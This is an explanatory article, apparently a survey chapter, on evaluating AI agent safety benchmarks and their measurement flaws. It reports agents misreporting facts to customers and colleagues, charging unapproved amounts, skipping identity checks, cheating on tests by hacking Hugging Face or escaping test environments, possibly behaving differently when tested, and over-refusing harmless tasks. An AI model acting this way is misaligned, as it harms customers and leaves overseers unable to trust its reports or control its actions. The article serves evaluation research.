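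A test needs enough legitimate tasks to measure over-refusal. ASTRA has 140 attack cases but only ten legitimate tasks, one for each assistant, so each legitimate task accounts for ten percentage points of the task success score. ASTRA also counts calls to nonexistent tools and calls with invalid inputs as violations. As a result, an agent that uses tools badly can look less safe than it is, which is the opposite of the problem with AgentHarm.

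### Agents that recognise a test

All of these results depend on the agent behaving in a test as it would in real use. An agent might notice that it is being tested, particularly when the tools return unrealistically simple results or the scenario is too neat. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a misaligned agent to an employee who passes every security audit and causes harm later. It concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent.

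This follows from the survey's definition, under which the agent behaves correctly in every evaluation. The definition doesn't establish whether such agents exist or how common they are. It also covers two different problems, since an agent can behave well because it recognises the test or because the test never included the unusual situation in which it goes wrong. A wider range of tests could catch the second kind of agent without deceiving it.

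Recognizing a test could also distort scores in the other direction, because an agent that believes no real person can be hurt may be more willing to comply with a harmful request. Attackers already try to exploit this, and one of the persuasion techniques in ASTRA is to claim the request is only a test.

More realistic tests should make it harder for an agent to recognise that it is being tested. The folders in ClawSafety contain the mixture of code, spreadsheets, chats and old emails that a real employee might have, and the agent does a good deal of ordinary work before the attack begins. Testers can't easily tell from the attack success rate alone whether this is enough to prevent the agent from recognising the test. They can search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also compare its behaviour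 in tests with logs from real use, although real attacks may be too rare for a close comparison.

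## Rule violations during ordinary tasks

An agent can also break a rule when nobody is attacking it and its task is harmless. In the airline example, the agent cancelled the right booking without getting the customer's explicit confirmation, and τ-bench passes the run because the final database is correct. An adversarial safety test would have nothing to score, because there is no attacker whose goal the agent could have met. To detect the violation, a scorer must compare the agent's actions with the airline's rules.

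### Checking what the agent read, said and did

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run like this a "corrupt success". Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, makes four comparisons within the record of a run:

| Check | What it compares | Result for the airline run |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The rules and the agent's actions | Fail: no explicit yes before the cancellation |
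| Policy faithfulness | The rules and what the agent said about them | Pass, if it explained the 24-hour rule correctly |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did and what it did | Pass, if it reported the cancellation |
| Data faithfulness | The tools' results and the facts the agent reported | Pass, if it gave the right fare and date |

Two further checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered her questions. Each of the six checks gives 1 or 0, and

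gated reward = τ-bench reward × the results of all six checks

The airline run's reward of 1 therefore becomes 0.

Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each τ-bench task. GPT-5 then judged the runs using the policy, the answer key and the full transcript. The violation rates below are calculated from the rounded success rates.

| Agent | Success | Success without violations | Successes that had a violation | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
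|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral Large 3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

In the shop, Mistral beat Kimi by 7 points on ordinary success but trailed it by 11 once violations counted as failures.

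The drops in pass^4 look large partly because a violation in any of the four runs makes the whole task count as failed. If GPT-5's violations in the shop had been spread randomly across its successful runs, its pass^4 would have fallen from 58% to about 17%. It fell only to 24%, so the violations were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

Some of the violations were serious. τ-bench passed all three of these airline runs:

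- Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got his consent, and charged $209 to his gift card.
- Kimi told a customer that his flight left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned a departure time of 11 p.m.
- A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but described her as a Gold member in its note to the human colleague taking over.

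Other violations were much milder. Kimi, for example, told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified, but left out an exception for cabin upgrades. The gated reward treats this the same as the $209 charge, so the 27% to 78% range doesn't measure how often runs were dangerous. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting violations by risk.

### What the manual review found

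Cao and colleagues also read all 131 airline runs that passed τ-bench but that the judge flagged. They confirmed 124 of them (95%) as corrupt successes. Because this review covered only flagged runs, it can't show how many violations the judge missed.

That gap matters because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, and it flagged a smaller share of its own successes than of either other agent's. The reviewers confirmed about the same share of flags for all three agents, so GPT-5 doesn't seem to have unfairly flagged the other agents. It could still have missed some of its own violations. Checking a sample of unflagged runs by hand would help settle this.

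The review also found faults in τ-bench itself. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel or change a ticket, but the rules allow neither. The correct end state is an unchanged database. GPT-5 and Mistral both passed, for the same accidental reason:

- GPT-5 refused to cancel or change the ticket and offered a new booking, which the rules allow. The customer agreed, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking.
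- Mistral agreed to cancel the ticket, against the rules. The conversation ended before it could do so.

GPT-5 handled the request well, except that it tried to transfer the customer to a human after she had refused. It would have failed if it had made the new booking, because τ-bench's database comparison rejects any change. But the task's written criteria require only that the agent leave the old ticket alone, so the two parts of the scorer contradict each other.

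### AgentPex and minor violations

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report an even higher rate of violations in *Willful Disobedience*. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules and to check each run against that list, without a hand-written answer key. They applied it to 424 runs on τ²-bench by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect reward, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

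Many of these violations were trivial. In 449 (62%) of the 723 that AgentPex recorded for Claude, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid. Another seven were subjective comments, such as telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". Some of the 48 runs may therefore contain nothing worse than a formatting error.

AgentPex also compares each run with a plan that a language model wrote for the task. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but lost points for not looking them up again afterwards. Checking would have been a sensible precaution, since a tool call can fail without reporting an error. But departing from a model's plan is weaker evidence of misconduct than breaking a rule the company wrote.

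The 83% isn't comparable with Cao and colleagues' figures because they tested whether the agent told the customer the truth but didn't test for messages combined with tool calls. The share of successful runs with a violation depends heavily on which rules the evaluator counts.

### Which violations matter for safety

Counting rule violations can rank agents in the wrong order for safety. o4-mini scored 80.6 out of 100 on AgentPex's measure of following the required workflow, compared with 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude. Unlike the other two, it never combined a message with a tool call. But only o4-mini skipped the required identity check before changing a customer's account, which it did seven times.

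Skipping the identity check does no harm when the caller owns the account. The database ends up correct, and the agent passes. The same behaviour would give an impostor control of somebody else's account. The check is there for dishonest callers, so a test with only honest ones is a poor measure of the harm that skipping it could cause.

The airline's confirmation rule works in a similar way. The customer in the recorded run had already asked for the cancellation, so skipping the confirmation did not harm her. The rule would have helped the customer whose agent cancelled the wrong reservation, because she could have objected when the agent named the reservation it was about to cancel.

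It therefore helps to ask what a violation would lead to if something else also went wrong, such as a misread booking or a lying customer. Sending a message together with a tool call would hardly matter. Doing arithmetic without the required calculator, as Claude did 11 times, could produce a wrong refund. An unapproved charge harms the customer even if nothing else goes wrong.

Sorting violations by severity takes judgment, and a company may have reasons for a rule that looks trivial to an outsider. Still, Sharma and colleagues recommend severity levels because developers who receive an alert for every stylistic slip will soon stop reading the alerts.

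### Scoring completion and compliance together

Some benchmarks build rules into their tasks. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) attaches 3,057 policies to 375 tasks in three business web applications. For example, policies require agents to ask the user before deleting a customer record, stay out of certain pages, and not invent data to fill in a form. When rules conflict, the organisation's take priority over the user's preferences, which take priority over the instructions for the task. An agent should therefore keep a new code repository private if company policy requires it, even if the user asks for a public one.

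Their main measure is

completion under policy = tasks completed with no violation / all tasks

An agent gets no credit if it does nothing on a task that requires action, or if it completes the task by breaking a rule. The three agents tested completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved at least one violation. A few of the policies deal with attacks, such as instructions hidden in a job title field, so not every violation was unprompted.

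Completion under policy fell from 18.2% with one active policy to 7.1% with five or more. Levy and colleagues warn that real companies often have dozens of policies in force at once. The fall could come from agents having more rules to break, rather than from confusion about combinations of rules. An agent that completed 24.3% of tasks regardless of the number of policies, and broke each policy independently at the rate implied by the 18.2%, would score about 6% with five.

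*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) includes both ordinary and adversarial situations. In its 356 tasks, the agent has a real browser, command line and file system inside an isolated environment. In some tasks the user means well and nobody else is involved, but the easiest solution is unsafe, such as deleting critical system files to free up disk space. In others the user is malicious, or a simulated colleague tries to manipulate the agent.

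Code checks the final state for harm, and GPT-4.1 reads the trajectory for unsafe attempts. The first two columns below leave out runs in which the agent failed before it reached the risky part of the task:

| Agent | Unsafe according to the judge | Unsafe according to the end state | Never reached the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 45% |
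| o3-mini | 73% | 32% | 43% |

o3-mini looks much safer than Claude Sonnet 4 when measured by the end state, but less safe when measured by the judge's verdicts. This is partly because the judge counts harmful attempts that failed. The judge can also recognise harmful content that leaves no other trace.

The two checks sometimes flagged different runs, even where their totals matched. In 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's tasks, the judge rated the run safe although the code had found actual harm. Many of these disagreements came from tasks that involved security or login details. Counting a run as unsafe if either check flagged it would raise Claude's unsafe rate from 49% to at least 64%.

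Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that harmless-looking requests with an easy but unsafe solution accounted for a large share of the unsafe behaviour, which is direct evidence of unprompted violations. In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found attack success rates of 25% to 60% after adding attackers to ordinary delivery and travel tasks, so those rates are not direct evidence of unprompted violations.

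### ShellBench and everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent comparison of correctness and safety on the same tasks. Its 100 tasks are based on common requests to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. The agent works in a cluttered folder that may contain outdated notes or phishing emails. For most tasks, a model judge applies separate criteria for correctness and safety, and the agent has to meet all of them to pass. In the clinic task, for example, the agent may use a private calendar entry to choose an appointment but mustn't reveal the entry in its reply.

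The study tested 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs. In 26,151 runs, the agent met every correctness criterion and would have passed a test of correctness alone, but 2,589 of these runs (9.9%) failed a safety criterion.

Some of the safety criteria partly measure completeness. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan for a child's school pickup. Agents failed it in 422 of 531 runs, and an answer that doesn't mention the pickup counts as a failure. By Koc and colleagues' reading, an answer also fails five others of the ten most-failed criteria in that set if it leaves out the relevant issue. An agent that does nothing would therefore look unsafe on these tasks but safe on many adversarial tests. Other failures were closer to the usual meaning of harm, such as the 214 of 531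 submissions in a freight task that recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

The judge's safety verdicts need some caution. Human graders agreed with 81 of the 84 passes they checked but only 10 of the 17 failures. Agents met 94% of safety criteria overall, so at those error rates the judge would wrongly pass about three criteria in 100 and wrongly fail about two. Because these errors nearly offset each other, the overall failure rate could be roughly right even if many of the flagged runs were acceptable. This is a rough estimate, since graders checked only 17 failures.

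### Model against harness

Koc and colleagues found that the model mattered much more than the harness. Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, they divided the variation in average scores as follows:

| Measure | Due to the model | Due to the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 95.7% | 0.4% |
| Share of runs that failed a safety criterion | 75.5% | 4.7% |

The rest of the variation comes from particular pairings of model and harness, along with chance. The model accounts for so much of the variation partly because the models' average pass rates range widely, from 18.8% to 62.5%. Among the five best models, the model accounted for 65.6% of the variation and the harness for 16.5%.

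The choice of harness can matter for a given model even when its average effect is small. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of runs in the Hermes harness and 53.2% in Claude Code. Liu and Han found a similar pattern in their coding comparison.

Most of the safety gap between the five harnesses came from runs in which the agent left no files and so failed every criterion. Agents failed a safety criterion in 17.5% of runs in Claude Code, the highest rate, and 14.5% in Codex, the lowest. Without the runs that left no files, all five harnesses had rates between 14.3% and 14.7%.

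The study has two conflicts of interest. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses. OpenClaw had the highest average pass rate, 0.01 percentage points above the Pi harness, but fell to fourth when Koc and colleagues removed the criteria on naming sources and spotting outdated information. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the tested models and finished within 1.1 points of the top. Neither conflict could easily explain the wide range of scores between models, but both are reasons not to read much into narrow leads.

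### Unauthorised actions during capability tests

In 2026, rule-breaking during capability tests had consequences outside the test environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines OpenAI agents that coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to cheat on cybersecurity tests. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

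The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. The article describes a METR report from May 2026 that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. That report covers agents that AI companies used internally, so the incidents weren't limited to tests.

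The cybersecurity tests were meant to measure whether agents could solve technical problems, but the agents' messages and actions also revealed an attack on another company. A count of solved problems wouldn't have shown this. A capability run can therefore provide evidence about safety if somebody reads the trajectory. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

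Records from more than a thousand agents are hard to review. Mother Jones reports that the investigators didn't have time to analyze them manually, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They found it unreliable for this work. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have detected it if it had.

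## Whether capability scores predict safety scores

Someone choosing a model for an agent usually sees published scores, not logs. The evidence gives them little reason to expect that a model with good capability scores will also be safe, or that one safety benchmark can stand in for the others. However, most of the studies that tested agents covered only about 20 models.

### Comparing two sets of scores

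Tests meant to measure the same thing should give similar results. For example, two prompt injection benchmarks should mostly agree on which models are vulnerable. Such agreement is called convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence is a lack of close agreement between tests meant to measure different things. If a safety benchmark ranked models in the same order as a science exam, it would probably be measuring much the same thing as the exam.

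Researchers often measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is +1 if two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several safety benchmarks on the same models. Here is how five of those models rank against each other on two of the benchmarks, with 1 as the safest:

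| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| o3-mini | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Mistral Large | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/120 = −0.70. Across all 19 models with both scores, ρ is only −0.33, which suggests a weaker trade-off between refusing harmful requests and resisting planted instructions.

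### Knowledge, task success and safety

Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers. They ran each model once per benchmark, using the official code. Three of the four safety benchmarks, AgentHarm, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test how a model behaves as an agent. The fourth, *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), has a model read the record of an agent's run and judge whether the agent acted safely.

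For capability, Wang and colleagues averaged each model's standardised scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then compared this knowledge composite and the safety scores with three other results:

- task success on 40 of τ²-bench's shop tasks
- how often the model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets, over 100 decisions in fictional scenarios
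- how safely it responded to 50 forbidden requests, each combined with three published jailbreak templates.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail or leaking | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge composite | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, adjusted for knowledge | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted for knowledge | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted for knowledge | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

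The R-Judge row uses specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels as safe.

Models that knew more tended to complete more tasks, but they also tended to choose blackmail or leaking more often. The second result is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the correlation between knowledge and safety runs from −0.85 to +0.09. When Wang and colleagues added 19 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16 across all 40, and it was +0.07 among the new models alone. The original figure may have been partly chance, or newer models may behave differently. We can't tell which from these data, because the interval for the change also includes zero.

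The evidence for a difference between the two results is stronger. On the 20 models with both scores, knowledge correlated +0.60 with task success and −0.41 with avoiding blackmail or leaking. The interval for the difference runs from 0.49 to 1.48. For these models, knowledge was a much better guide to whether an agent would finish a job than to whether it would behave well under pressure. Wang and colleagues didn't run τ²-bench on the newer models, so nobody knows whether the difference holds for them.

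To adjust for knowledge, they predicted each model's safety rank and task-success rank from its knowledge rank, then correlated the errors in the two predictions. This is roughly like comparing models with equal knowledge. After the adjustment, none of the safety scores was detectably correlated with task success.

That doesn't prove that safety scores and task success are independent. With 18 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or stronger. The interval for the correlation between AgentHarm scores and task success runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so agents with higher task success could do considerably worse on AgentHarm or slightly better.

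The adjustment also covers only exam knowledge, not planning or tool use. In a pilot, Wang and colleagues tried the function-calling leaderboard BFCL but found that its scores rewarded strict call syntax. The study therefore gives no direct evidence on whether choosing the right tools or following a reference trajectory predicts safety. Its only measure of agents at work is one run of 40 shop tasks per model.

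The strongest adjusted correlation, +0.72, is between AgentHarm and resisting jailbreaks. This is convergent evidence because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The interval is wide (+0.17 to +0.97), and the correlation excludes two models that had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would include zero.

### Eighteen models in three different orders

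Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. These are the ranks of seven of them, calculated from their scores:

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18th | 17th | 1st |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15th | 11th | 2nd |
| o3-mini | 1st | 6th | 4th |
| Nova Lite | 2nd | 5th | 5th |
| GPT-4o | 8th | 3rd | 12th |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6th | 1st | 13th |
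| Mistral Large | 14th | 9th | Joint 17th |

A company that picked its model by AgentHarm score would choose Llama 3.1 8B, which comes last on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. Nova Lite and o3-mini do fairly well on all three tests.

Recognising a risk, ignoring a planted instruction and refusing a crime are different things, so the benchmarks can disagree without any of them being wrong, and one score can't replace another. Random variation in the choice of test items probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since each benchmark ranked the models in nearly the same order when Wang and colleagues resampled its items. They didn't repeat the runs, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary between runs.

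Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety across 18 models. Across their first seven models it had been −0.64. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what unrelated rankings would produce. The early figure is therefore little evidence that training models to refuse crimes makes them too suspicious of innocent behaviour. Leaving out one developer's models can still move the 18-model correlation to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

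AgentDojo should have provided a convergent check on InjecAgent, but only five models have AgentDojo scores, too few for a useful comparison.

### How always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690

R-Judge has 569 records of agents carrying out tasks, averaging fewer than three turns each. In one, a user who is leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and it turns off the security cameras too. People labelled 52.7% of the records unsafe. A model reads each record, writes an analysis and labels it safe or unsafe.

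Yuan and colleagues rank models by F1, with precision as the share of "unsafe" labels that are right and recall as the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Suppose a program ignores the records and always answers "unsafe". It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of records that really are unsafe, written π. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)

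With π = 0.527, this is 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690.

Yuan and colleagues compared 11 models with random guessing, which scores 0.51. Only GPT-4o did better, scoring 0.74. On the records with planted instructions, Llama 2 7B labelled 91.5% of the unsafe records as unsafe, but also 92.5% of the safe ones. It had no useful ability to tell them apart, yet it scored 0.63 on those records, compared with 0.56 for guessing.

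In the 2026 audit, five of the 21 models with valid R-Judge results scored below 0.690, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Two of the other models show how little F1 can reveal:

| | o3-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe records caught | About 55% | Nearly all |
| Safe records labelled safe | 97% | 4% |
| F1 | 0.70 | About 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.52 |

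Wang and colleagues report o3-mini's F1, and Llama's F1 follows from its other scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two rows, so a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.5. On specificity alone, a model could get a perfect score by always answering "safe".

R-Judge scores also correlate with capability more strongly on some measures than on others. The correlation with MMLU is +0.76 for F1 and +0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only +0.16 for specificity. Models with higher MMLU scores seem to be better at spotting danger, but not much less likely to raise false alarms.

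### A small model with a high safety score

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the three Llama models in the comparison, had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, at 0.89 out of 1. This score counts a failed attempt at a crime as safe, so the model may have been bad at using the tools. Its InjecAgent results fit that explanation, because only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid. It resisted the attack in 32% of the valid runs. That figure would be 12% if every invalid run counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe.

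However, refusal probably accounts for the larger part of the AgentHarm score. In the experiments on tool descriptions discussed earlier, Pan and colleagues reported that the same model refused 94% of AgentHarm's requests. Refusal rates also correlated with AgentHarm safety at 0.69 across the 19 models in the audit. That correlation is high, but some models could still look safe because they fail at the harmful tasks.

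Refusing a lot isn't the same as recognising harm, either. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed AgentHarm to measure both the propensity and the ability of agents to do harm, and a single score can't separate them. The three agents in this invented example would all get 0.89:

| | Refuses harmful tasks | Refuses harmless counterparts | Score on harmless counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses selectively | 87% | 0% | 85% |
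| Refuses almost everything | 87% | 87% | 11% |
| Tries everything and usually fails | 0% | 0% | 11% |

A tester can identify the agent that fails by looking at refusals of harmful tasks, but can't tell the other two apart that way. The score on harmless counterparts identifies the selective agent, though it doesn't show what is wrong with the others. The tester needs both measures, along with counts of invalid outputs and of runs in which the agent took a first harmful step.

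Wang and colleagues checked for blanket refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful. Claude 3 Haiku, which ranked second on AgentHarm, refused 60% of them, o3-mini refused 30%, and no other model refused more than 15%. Across 17 models, AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how often models refused these questions. This makes it less likely that blanket refusal explains the AgentHarm ranking as a whole, but the questions don't involve tools, and models often behave differently as agents.

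### Agreement in other studies

Li and colleagues, who catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks, also tested 12 newer models on four of them. Besides AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, they used ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal limits to meet a performance target. These are the rates of unsafe behaviour for four of the models:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
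|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

They measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.10, no better than chance, and they concluded that different benchmarks can lead to contradictory judgments about safety.

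This result is weaker than it looks. Ten of the 11 models with complete results scored 0% on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranked them. The AgentDojo column is also odd. Every attack on three leading models supposedly succeeded, yet none of InjecAgent's attacks on them worked, even though both benchmarks test prompt injection. Grok 4.20, the least safe of the 11 on the other three benchmarks, appears to be the safest on AgentDojo.

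Li and colleagues believe the vulnerability is real. They argue that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, and point out that the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's settings. But the rankings would be just as consistent if the scale were reversed. They calculated attack success as 1 minus a "security" score, which would reverse the results if that score already counted successful attacks. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures whether this happened. When W is recalculated from those figures, with tied models sharing a rank, reversing the AgentDojo column raises it from about 0.19 to 0.56.

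The evidence on chatbots is better because testing many of them is cheaper. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. Scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, which is strong evidence that the two measure similar things. Both correlated at around −0.7 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench partly by becoming too cautious.

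A single underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation in safety scores between models, while three factors explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpret the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness and sensitivity to context-dependent harm. The third may partly reflect the scoring method, because the two benchmarks that define it are also the only two that use string matching.

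### Do safety scores measure capability?

The argument that they do goes back at least to Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They used the term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score and compared it with safety benchmarks, mostly using 26 chat models. About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. These are some of the correlations, with every benchmark scored so that higher is safer:

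| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Resisting the attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The numbers are out of date because the models are old, but the pattern is still useful. A larger model will usually do better on ETHICS without any safety work, because the test measures knowledge of what people consider wrong. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may be more closely correlated with capability than tests of how a model tends to behave. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, and recommend reporting it for every new safety benchmark.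 R-Judge seems to fit the pattern, since it tests whether models recognize risks, and models with more general knowledge get higher F1 scores.

There is also good reason to think that some safety tests measure something other than capability. Wang and colleagues found that o3-mini avoided blackmail or leaking in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%, although the three models had similar knowledge scores. Differences between developers remained after adjusting for knowledge, which is consistent with developers' training choices affecting safety. However, this is only an association, the study included few models from each developer, and its measure of knowledge leaves out much of what makes an agent capable.

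*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions when given the tools, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability and concludes that the two are largely unconnected. It measured capability with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Ren and colleagues had used the same site, under its earlier name, as a benchmark of *alignment*. Whether safety and capability seem connected therefore depends partly on how researchers label a test.

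A correlation near zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. If more capable agents attempted fewer harmful tasks but completed more of those they attempted, their harm scores could match those of weaker agents. Capability would then seem unrelated to safety, although it affected both parts of the score.

Li and colleagues recommend comparing safety among agents that do about equally well on harmless tasks. Differences in their harm scores should then come mostly from how often they attempt harm.
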